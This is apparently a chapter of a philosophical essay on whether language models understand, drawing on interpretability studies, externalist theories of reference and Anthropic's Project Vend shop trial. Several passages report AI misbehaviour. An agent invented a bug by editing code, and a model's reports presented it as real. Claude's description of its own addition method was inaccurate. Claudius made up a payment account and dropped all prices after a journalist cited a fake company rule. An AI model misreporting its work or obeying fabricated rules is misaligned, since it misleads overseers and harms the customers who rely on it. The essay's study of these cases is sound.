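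The network, known as Othello-GPT, almost always produced legal moves. The researchers had left games that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of its training, and it almost always produced legal moves in those too. They then trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's activity. Simple probes that classified pieces as "black" or "white" did badly. More complex probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, but a sceptic could say that the probes, rather than the network, had worked out the board. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained simple probes to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and these read nearly every square correctly.

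Both teams also altered the network's record of the board, for example by changing the colour of one disc. Othello-GPT then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is better evidence than the bridge experiment, because the network computed legal moves for a position that had never occurred in the game.

The network's record of the board is not perfect, and Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely on it less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough when few squares are left. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal records of the board in larger language models. But a game with 64 squares and no hidden information is much easier to follow than events such as a war or a divorce.

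On the internal-state criterion, there is a good case that Othello-GPT understands the board position. Whether it understands Othello is a further question, because people play to win. Li and colleagues trained one version on random games and another on championship games, then measured which squares affected each network's preferred move. The random-game network's move depended only on the squares that made it legal, while the championship network's move also depended on distant squares, as a good player's choice would.

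A practice-based theorist could accept that Othello-GPT represents the state of all 64 squares and still deny that it understands the game. Nobody has agreed to play against it, and nobody can accuse it of cheating when it produces an illegal move. Her best argument is that knowing where the discs are is only part of understanding an activity in which one person tries to beat another. Comparing the network to an electronic scoreboard at a football match would be less convincing, because Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to produce moves, while a scoreboard doesn't use the score to decide anything.

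### From memorising sums to computing them

The third experiment concerns sums that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 whenever the total was 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. They gave the network many correct sums but did not give it the rule.

The network first memorised its training sums, soon getting nearly all of them right while doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this sudden change *grokking*, from a science-fiction word for deep understanding. When they examined the network's internal workings, they found a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. This circuit turns each number into an angle on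 a circle and adds the angles.

A full turn of 360° stands for 113, so 55 becomes 55/113 × 360° = 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. These angles add up to 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°. Dropping the full turn subtracts 113 from the sum and leaves the angle for 13, since 13/113 × 360° = 41.4°.

The network has no protractor, but it can store the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them using formulas from school trigonometry:

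cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Here cos a = −0.997, sin a = 0.083, cos b = −0.692 and sin b = −0.722. The first formula gives 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4°. The second gives 0.662, which is the sine of the same angle.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network separates them by using several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds. On a second circle that turns 40 times as fast, for example, 14 scores −0.61, which brings its combined score down to 0.39. Some wrong answers also score close to 1 on the fast circle, such as 30, which scores 0.99. But 30 scores only 0.59 on the slow circle, so its combined score is 1.58, compared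 with 2 for 13. The real network used five circles.

To follow the change from memorising to computing, the researchers tested the network at various points in training, both with the circuit switched off and with everything else switched off. The circuit formed gradually while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers. The jump in accuracy came when training removed those answers. This happened only when the researchers penalised large weights, which makes it harder to store thousands of separate answers.

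The experiment shows that training on examples can replace a stored table with a general procedure, so a trained network need not work like Block's machine. It doesn't show that the network understands much. The network can do only one kind of sum and, like a pocket calculator, cannot connect its sums with anything else. The result matters more for language models because researchers have since found related methods in them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes one.

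Researchers who have found the circuit can predict what the network will do with all 12,769 pairs of numbers, whereas Wittgenstein's teacher had to wait to see what the pupil would write after 1000. A practice-based theorist can accept the explanation in terms of sines and cosines and still say that it only explains what the network does. In her view, 13 is the right answer because of how people use the rule, and a slightly different circuit would have produced wrong answers just as easily.

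### Several mechanisms for one answer

Large models rarely rely on a single circuit. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses at least three mechanisms at once. One estimates that the total is about 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce the answer, 95.

Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare the model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. But mixing methods is not in itself a sign of poor understanding. Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head might think that the answer is a bit over 90 and ends in 5, which is sensible and shows some grasp of how numbers work.

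The mixture is more of a problem when a poor mechanism overrides a good one. For example, if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, provided there are any apples. The argument is valid but silly, and models accept it less readily than an equally valid argument about apples, edible fruits and fruits. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice a misleading shortcut and override it, whereas the mechanisms in a model seem to lack any central control.

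An internal-state theorist would therefore have to find out what produced many of the model's answers before she could say that it understands syllogisms.

The finding matters less on the practice-based criterion. People rarely ask which part of a colleague's brain produced an opinion before holding her to it. A practice-based theorist can therefore accept that models contain good circuits and still deny that they understand, because no circuit makes a model a member of a community of speakers. But for the same reason, she can't cite the bad circuits as evidence that models don't understand.

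### How the model says it adds

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. None of the mechanisms they had found worked like that. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the model's report "has little to do with how it actually attained the result".

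The model learned to add by getting sums right, and it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Nothing in its training had to connect the two, so its explanation need not describe its own method. People are also bad at reporting their own thinking. In experiments on choice blindness, participants pick one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and they often explain confidently why they chose it.

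The mismatch is good evidence that Claude did not understand how it adds, but it is little evidence about whether Claude understands addition. A child who answers "95" at once and then recites the school method may not know how she got the answer either. Her teacher will still be satisfied, because the teacher wanted to know why 95 is right, and the school method is a good reason.

The mismatch should therefore not trouble a practice-based theorist who follows Brandom. In the game of giving and asking for reasons, Claude gave a good reason. She can deny that Claude understands only because it has no standing in the game. The finding does support one part of Fenoglio's view, his refusal to treat a model's account of its own processing as evidence of standing. When the account sounds just like a person's, the model most likely learned it from people.

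### Good definitions and good predictions

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams that included Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, tested models' behavior to find out what might be missing from their internal states.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* introduced the term in its title, which refers to the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers asked models to define concepts and then use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill a gap in such a poem, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked about the word, it recognised that it didn't. A person who can explain the rhyme scheme would hardly ever do this. The researchers concluded that tests designed for people are a poor guide to models that fail in such different ways.

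By the internal-state criterion, GPT-4o had at least some of the right knowledge, but whatever produced its definition did not guide its choice of word. This counts against understanding if understanding means grasping how things are connected and acting on it. Wittgenstein would have reached the same conclusion without looking inside the model, since he treated application as the criterion. If a later model filled the gap correctly every time, an internal-state theorist would have to consider whether it had made the missing connection, but someone who thinks understanding requires a place in a social practice could accept that it had and still deny that it understood.

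In the other paper, researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, this should have been easy. The forces it gave did not fit Newton's law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one set of solar systems to another.

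The network seems closer to the imaginary LOOK-UP than to EQUATION, though it was not simply consulting a table. It may have learned many local regularities that work only for orbits. It could still have understood something about orbits. Johannes Kepler understood a good deal about them without having the law of gravitation, and he described the planets' orbits with great accuracy in the early seventeenth century, long before Newton explained them. The experiment is strong evidence that the network did not understand gravity, but much weaker evidence that it did not understand orbits.

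It also shows that training, which led a network to the underlying principle for sums on a circle, doesn't always do so. A network may need only local regularities to make accurate predictions. Researchers who want to know whether a model has a principle must look for it inside the model or, as here, set a task that only the principle makes easy. The result doesn't support the practice-based view, because a network that had recovered Newton's law exactly would have had no more standing among physicists than this one.

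### Injected thoughts

Claude's account of how it adds numbers was wrong, but models might still be able to report on some of their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tests this by putting a known state into a model and asking whether the model notices it. The paper reports that models can notice the state in certain scenarios and can sometimes identify it.

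Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", they recorded a model's activity on a prompt about bread and subtracted its activity on neutral prompts. They told the model that they could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on half the trials. Then they added a multiple of the direction to its activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. They did this for 821 concepts, at many layers and strengths.

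When the researchers injected nothing, no answer reported detecting a thought in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. When they injected something, the results depended heavily on the layer. At the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent answers and 31.7% of Llama's reported a thought. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had some access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it, so that a model injected with "bread" might guess "cake". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify what it was. When a model does name the right concept, this may simply be because injecting "bread" makes it more likely to output "bread".

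Even the evidence for detection needs some caution, because injection can make a model agree to strange things. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the more reliable settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it agreed to either of these, so some of the detection is probably real. Macar, a lead author of another study of open models, reports that the ability is absent in models that have had only pretraining, and appears when developers train them further on preferences between answers.

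For an internal-state theorist, this is evidence that some models have a crude sensitivity to disturbances in their own processing, but it is little evidence about whether they understand anything else. A practice-based theorist may compare them to a smoke alarm, which detects a fire but can't identify what is burning. She should not make too much of the apples, however, because the same reasoning could rule out understanding in people. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on an influential account by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people also notice that something is going on in their minds and then make up a plausible story about what it is.

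### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offered a possible explanation of why models can report some of what goes on inside them but not the rest. The team, at Anthropic, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. For each layer they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

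J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)]

Here h is the list of numbers at a layer, the fraction measures how much the final list changes when the earlier one does, and E is the average. Averaging picks out what generally disposes the model to say a word and filters out effects peculiar to one text. The team calls the part of the network's activity that these directions capture the *J-space*. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in that activity.

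Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the model's J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test with 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

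They also replaced "France" with "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to three different questions. So one internal state served several purposes, which is what we should look for on Beckmann and Queloz's account of understanding. But the method often failed. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

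Much of what a model does seems to bypass the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model can also break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and altering them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

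This may explain the mismatch between how a model adds and how it says it adds, since a model that adds without using the J-space would have little information to use when asked how it did so. Dehaene and colleagues suggest something similar but say the evidence isn't yet sufficient. They compare the J-space to the brain's "global workspace", which in their theory makes a piece of information available for speech, reasoning and action at once. They also stress that the model has no body and no enduring memory of events.

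When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space directions, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at translation and at writing sonnets, and with the heaviest suppression it failed almost all questions that required an intermediate step. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

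For an internal-state theorist, this is some of the best evidence so far, because it comes from widely used models and connects particular states with reasoning. It has limits. Anthropic was studying its own products, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model. The method finds only concepts named by a single token. It also yields a list of words without showing how the model combines them. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom, which anyone who understood the sentence would know.

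A practice-based theorist can accept that the model has concepts it can use in speech and reasoning. She will say that these give it something to report, but that taking part in a practice also requires other people who are entitled to a report and can object if it is false. The paper's last experiment is harder for her to dismiss.

Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished records of an AI agent's work, added a question asking it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with honest, principled reflections. They then tested the model on records in which an agent had failed to find a bug in some software and had invented one by editing the code. The model had to write a brief progress report, without being asked to reflect. On a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 presents the invented bug as real, its average score was 0.25 before this training and 0.07 after it.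 Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had also become more active in its J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the score rose to 0.22.

Training the model to account for its conduct when asked also made it more honest when it wasn't asked to explain itself. A practice-based theorist could take this as support for her view that giving reasons shapes what a speaker is like, and still deny that the model understands honesty, because nobody can hold it to what it reports. But the improvement depended on states inside the model, and almost all of it disappeared when the researchers removed those states.

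## Whether inner states get their content from a community

The internal-state criterion and the practice-based criterion may be connected. A state represents something only if it has content, and several philosophers hold that people's words and thoughts get part of their content from the society around them. If the same is true of models, nobody could learn what a model's states are about by examining the model alone, and the internal-state criterion would include a social condition.

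### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought of both as deciduous trees, so nothing he associated with "elm" distinguished it from "beech". Yet if he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech, he would have been wrong. Putnam concluded that his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could tell the trees apart and he relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

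Putnam then imagined a duplicate of himself on another planet, where people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. The duplicate is in the same inner state as Putnam, but his word "elm" refers to beeches. In a better-known version, the planet's rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and the word "water" there refers to that liquid. The water example shows that reference can depend on a speaker's physical surroundings, but only the tree example shows that it can depend on other people.

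Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagines a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years and knows a good deal about it. The man tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with him.

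Burge next imagines the man with the same body and personal history, but among people who use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including the one in his thigh. In that society, the man's belief is true. Burge argues that it is also a different belief, because his word there doesn't stand for arthritis and he has no other word that does. So what the man believes depends partly on his society, although nothing inside him has changed.

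One reply is that the man has the same private notion of his illness in both societies, and that in ours he is only wrong about a word. This would explain why he behaves the same way in both. But the man accepts that he was wrong about his illness, rather than telling his doctor that he meant something else by "arthritis" and was right all along. It seems reasonable to keep both kinds of content. His private notion explains what he does, and the community's use of the word helps determine whether his beliefs are true.

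### A man with no past

Putnam's duplicate grew up among people who spoke as he did. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson imagined a duplicate with no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to go on writing philosophy, and nobody notices the difference.

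Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and cannot mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson even doubted that Swampman had any thoughts.

Davidson seems right about the friends. Swampman is in the same position as the AI therapist that has met only one of two indistinguishable women called Alex. The rest is much harder to accept. If Swampman goes out to dinner with four other people and the bill is $90, he will work out that each owes $18, and he will object if the waiter has charged for a bottle nobody ordered. He does this with the same brain processes Davidson used, so it would be strange to deny that he understands division because of how he was created. History seems to matter most for which particular person or thing a thought is about, and less for understanding how things are connected.

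Those who think content depends on history sometimes dismiss our intuitions about Swampman because nobody will ever meet him. That reply is fair for people but weaker for language models, because developers copy models every day and two models with different histories could have identical weights.

### How a model's words might refer

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply Putnam's idea to language models, together with Kripke's view that a chain of speakers connects our use of a name with its original bearer. They imagine a picnic at which ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one sentence about him, which contained the same mistake: Kurt Gödel proved this result. Luke has still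 said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel instead.
2. So a speaker can refer to someone without having true beliefs about him, having met him or being able to recognise him.
3. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
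4. The text that a model learns from consists of words with the same kind of history.
5. So if the model belongs to the community too, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

If this is right, the octopus on the cable received more than bare patterns, because the islanders' words had a history whether or not the octopus knew it. Mandelkern and Linzen think models look like members of our speech community because models converse in ordinary ways, but they leave open whether models are members. They ask only whether a model's words refer to anything, not whether the model itself does.

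A critic may object that Luke intends to use the name as others do, while a model intends nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children use names successfully without having thoughts about speech communities, so the intention need only be implicit, and a model might have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the right intentions and that deferring to a community is no substitute for them. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, disputes the third step, arguing that a word's history does not generally explain what it refers to.

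Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would say he had joined our speech community. This is a good reason to think that speakers need not perceive the things they talk about. It is a weaker reason to count language models as members of the community, since a critic can say that we accept Izzy because he is a person who wants to get out.

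### Baggio and Murphy's rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists, who hold that meaning depends on the speaker's own mind. They accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument may work for proper names and for words such as "water". But "democracy" and "love" do not trace back to an object that somebody once named, and "here" refers to wherever the speaker is, so it is unclear what it could refer to when a model writes it. These examples are a good reason not to extend the argument to every word, but they do not affect the argument for "Peano" and "elm".

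They also doubt that a model's input has the right kind of history, because GPT-4 receives "motionlessness" as the tokens "motion" and "lessness", which need not have a history of their own. This objection is weak, since the name "Peano" that Luke read referred to Peano even though its separate letters never did.

Baggio and Murphy's main objection is that even if outside facts help settle what a word refers to, the speaker's mental states determine how those facts matter. If Luke names his cat Peano and writes "Peano is asleep on the radiator", he is referring to the cat, however logicians have used the name. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they conclude that people, not words, refer to things.

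The cat example suggests that Baggio and Murphy are right about the role of the speaker's mind. It also shows how inner states and a community can work together, because the community supplies a referent only to someone who uses the word as the community does. But Baggio and Murphy also claim that models lack the mental structures that connect language with the world. They offer little evidence for this from inside models, and a model's states for a bridge or a board position are at least candidates for such structures.

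Some who deny that a language model refers to anything still want its biography of Peano to be true or false, since otherwise nobody could check it. They suggest that its sentences are about whatever they would be about if a person had written them. That is enough for fact-checking, but it doesn't show that the model understands what it writes, since a railway timetable is about trains in the same way without understanding them.

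### Training as selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what could make a model's internal states, rather than its words, be about something in the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They don't think conversation alone could, because what two speakers share depends on what their own states are already about. To show that sensors alone wouldn't be enough either, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect words with sights and movements, but it would still be learning from records left by other beings, as a language model does.

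Their own view is that a state that carries information about a thing represents it only if selection favoured the state for carrying that information. For example, evolution favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges.

A language model gets its information through text, which people wrote after dealing with the world. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training that rewards accurate answers to explain how a model's states are selected for a function. Suppose many people write as if Sydney were the capital of Australia. Training that only rewards prediction will favour whatever people tend to write. But a rater who knows better will reward "Canberra", and training will then strengthen the states that helped to produce that answer. Because they are strengthened due to a fact about Australia, these states acquire the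 function of tracking that fact. If they later lead the model to answer "Sydney", they have failed at their function, even if many people would have written the same.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough to give inner states content in narrow domains such as board games, where the next legal move depends on the position. Othello-GPT's record of the board would then have content even if nobody had rated its moves.

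On this account, people give a model's states content by writing its training text and deciding which answers are good. But content need not come from a community, since evolution selected the edge-detecting cells without one. Some recent robots also learn from images and movements, and their training favours states that help them act successfully. A robot's state for a cup might get its function partly from training in which the robot dropped cups.

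### Which views people combine

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions in the debate by their answers to four yes-or-no questions. Do models have the part of meaning that consists in relations among words? Do their words refer because the models' inner structure resembles the structure of the world? Do their words refer because of causes outside the model, such as the text it learned from? And does reference of this last kind require human feedback, so that only chatbots have it? The answers can be combined in sixteen ways, though some combinations are contradictory. Søgaard finds that people have defended five of the sixteen, and he defends a sixth.

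| Defended by | Relations among words | Reference through inner structure | Reference through outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle; Bender and Koller | No | No | No |
| Baggio and Murphy | Yes | No | No |
| Lyre | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | No | Only with human feedback |
| Søgaard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some entries are approximate. Mandelkern and Linzen's "yes" depends on whether models belong to our speech community, and Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that feedback may be unnecessary for board games.

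Søgaard uses a version of the Swampman thought experiment to object to the view that a model's words can refer only if it has had feedback. In it, developers put a model through feedback training, but the model already does so well that none of its weights change. If reference requires feedback, the model's words refer after this training but did not before, even though the model is the same. If people then copy both versions, only some of the identical copies have words that refer, which Søgaard finds absurd.

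Even if the two copies differ in what they refer to, this is a poor reason to say that only one of them understands. History can matter between otherwise identical things. For example, a shopkeeper who learns that a banknote is a perfect forgery has a reason to refuse it. But nobody would have a similar reason to prefer one copy's advice to the other's.

He also objects to relying on outside causes alone. Two networks learn from the same sentence, "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" from "slams", and the other learns to predict it from "Benny". The words they learned from have the same history, but the first network seems to understand the sentence better. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that they were discussing reference rather than understanding, but they would then have to agree that the difference in understanding lies inside the networks.

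Søgaard thinks that words get their reference in different ways, names mostly from chains of speakers and colour words mostly from inner structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study that gives some evidence for the claim about colour. Researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical computer codes, and it then produced good codes for other colours. Inner structure could hardly single out Peano in this way, because a description of one mathematician may fit another better, as Luke's belief fitted Gödel. Søgaard's view also fits what seems right about Swampman, who can do division but has never met Davidson's friends.

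### Referring to a thing and understanding it

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) challenges Coelho Mollo and Millière, who decline to say whether models understand anything, to explain what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference makes a model's statements true or false, which matters to anyone who relies on them. But it is not much evidence of understanding. Putnam could refer to elms without knowing how they differ from beeches, and Burge's patient had beliefs about arthritis while misunderstanding what arthritis is. Their community determined what they were talking about where their own understanding was insufficient. A model might likewise inherit reference to everything people write about and understand very little of it.

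If a model inherits content from a practice, then the practice helped form it, but this does not guarantee that the model takes part in the practice, has normative standing in it or has anything at stake. Burge's patient does take part, because he lets his doctor correct him. Similarly, an assistant will usually change its answer if a forester tells it that the tree in a photograph is a beech. But the patient will remember the correction, while the assistant's weights stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake with the next user.

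Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, point out that if meanings depend partly on a community's usage, then language models may change them, because people adopt wording that models produce. They cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. However, something can change a community's usage without belonging to the community, as the printing press did when it helped to standardise English spelling.

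### A model that nobody has used

We can use an imagined case to separate being formed by a practice from taking part in it. A company finishes training a model, including the training on human ratings, and goes bankrupt before launch. The weights remain on a disk, and no member of the public has ever asked the model anything. Does the model understand photosynthesis?

A model that has been trained but not yet deployed has never taken part in a social practice, beyond having people rate its answers. This matters more than the fact that it isn't running, since a botanist still understands photosynthesis when she is asleep. Lyre would presumably say that the model has very little social grounding. Mandelkern and Linzen would lose their main reason for counting it as a member of our speech community, since it converses with nobody. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, its internal states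 already have their content, because selection took place during training. Anyone who holds that understanding requires taking part in a social practice has to say that the model understands nothing.

A year later another company buys the disk and launches the model unchanged. The first user, a schoolgirl, asks why the grass under her tent has turned yellow. The model explains that grass needs light to make chlorophyll. She asks whether the grass would have stayed green under a sheet of glass, and the model says it probably would, unless the grass got too hot. If the model understands photosynthesis when it gives these answers, it must have understood it on the disk, because its weights have not changed and her questions contained no information about chlorophyll.

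A system does not seem to need a place in a practice to understand photosynthesis. A practice-based theorist could say that the model will understand it only after years of answering questions and accepting correction. But if its weights stay fixed over those years, this is no easier to believe than that a new law taking effect at midnight could make an assistant understand contracts. Human practices still contributed a great deal to the model, since people who had studied plants wrote the text it learned from, and raters rewarded the better explanations.

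We could remove this dependence too by imagining a counterpart to Swampman, a disk that a fault has filled by chance with exactly the same numbers. The model on that disk would give the schoolgirl the same explanation. Its word "Peano" would have no connection with Peano, at least until it had dealt with people who use the name. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, its states would not be about grass either, but it is hard to believe that this would leave it with no grasp of how light and leaves are connected.

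Nobody will ever find such a disk, because even if each of a model's trillion weights were as simple as a coin toss, the odds of getting them all right by chance would be about one in 10 to the power of 300 billion. Every language model that anyone will examine got its internal states from training, mostly on text written by people. An internal-state theorist can therefore accept that a community helped give those states their content, and still deny that the model needs a place in the community now.

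## Which criterion should govern which attribution

The two criteria give different verdicts on the model on the disk even when everyone agrees about its weights and history. But people who ask whether a model understands usually have a decision to make. They may want to know whether to rely on an answer, where the model will fail next, who should be held responsible for a mistake, or whether the model itself can be wronged. A criterion that helps with one of these decisions may be useless for another. We can test this on a system that dealt with real customers and money.

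### A shop with a discount for nearly everyone

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for paying. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work. Claudius had a tool for keeping notes because the full record of the business was too long for it to process at once.

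Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. Customers talked it into giving out discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave away one tungsten cube and sold others at a loss because it had quoted prices without doing any research. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

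Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. For a time it also told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up, and on 1 April it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

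Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that trading improved a great deal in the second phase. Anthropic used newer models, let Claudius see what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second Claude model acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 25% discount on a $4 item costs the shop $1, whereas a refund costs it $4. Cutting ten such discounts to two would therefore save $8, which two extra refunds would cancel out.

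Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the system. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a journalist who cited an obviously fake company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the newspaper ended the trial after three weeks.

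### Relying on an answer

A customer who asks Claudius where to send $12 and is given the made-up account needs to know whether the account is correct. She can find that out without asking whether Claudius understands payments. A sticker on the refrigerator showing the correct account would serve her better, even though a sticker understands nothing. If she can't check the answer, it would help to know how Claudius produced it, because an account number copied from the shop's records deserves more trust than one that merely looks like an account number. Internal-state theorists look for this kind of evidence, but the customer has no way to get it.

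The customer's place in a practice gives her a different reason to go ahead. If Anthropic has promised to refund any misdirected payment, she can send the money without worrying about how Claudius works. People post parcels on the same basis, with no opinion about what the driver understands. The promise makes it reasonable to act on the answer without making the answer more likely to be true.

Fenoglio describes such made-up answers as fluent text that lacks entitlement, rather than as failures of reasoning. This description identifies what was wrong with the payment details, since no one was entitled to give them out, but it doesn't help the customer recognise the next made-up answer.

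### Predicting the next mistake

To predict how Claudius would treat its next customer, we would want to know whether it understood what a discount is. A shop that gives a discount gives up some money, usually in the hope of gaining something else, such as a regular customer. A 25% discount leaves a profit only if

0.75 × price > cost,

which means that the normal price must be more than a third above cost. A can that cost the shop $2 and sells for $2.60 would go for $1.95, at a loss. And if 99% of customers qualify, the discount rewards nobody in particular and is simply a lower price.

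On the internal-state criterion, Claudius understood discounts if it had internal states that connected discounts with their costs and with who qualified for them, and if those states guided its offers. Its behavior has several possible explanations. It may have lacked the connection and produced the kind of reply people give to good advice. It may have had the connection, but something else in the model outweighed it. Anthropic suspects something like this, because it thinks training models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Or Claudius may have forgotten its decision. Its weights did not change, so the plan to drop discount codes survived only in its notes and in whatever text it could still process, and Anthropic says that memory was a substantial problem. Forgetting could explain why Claudius went back to offering codes even if it understood discounts.

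Further tests could separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat the employee's argument to the model before each new request. If it then stopped offering codes, the problem was probably memory. They could also ask it, in a written exercise with no customer to please, which of ten discounts would lose money. If it did well on the exercise and gave in only to customers who pleaded, it had the connection but did not act on it. They could then look for internal states that respond to a loss-making price, and test whether those states control the offer once the model's response to a customer's wishes is weakened. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes such a test.

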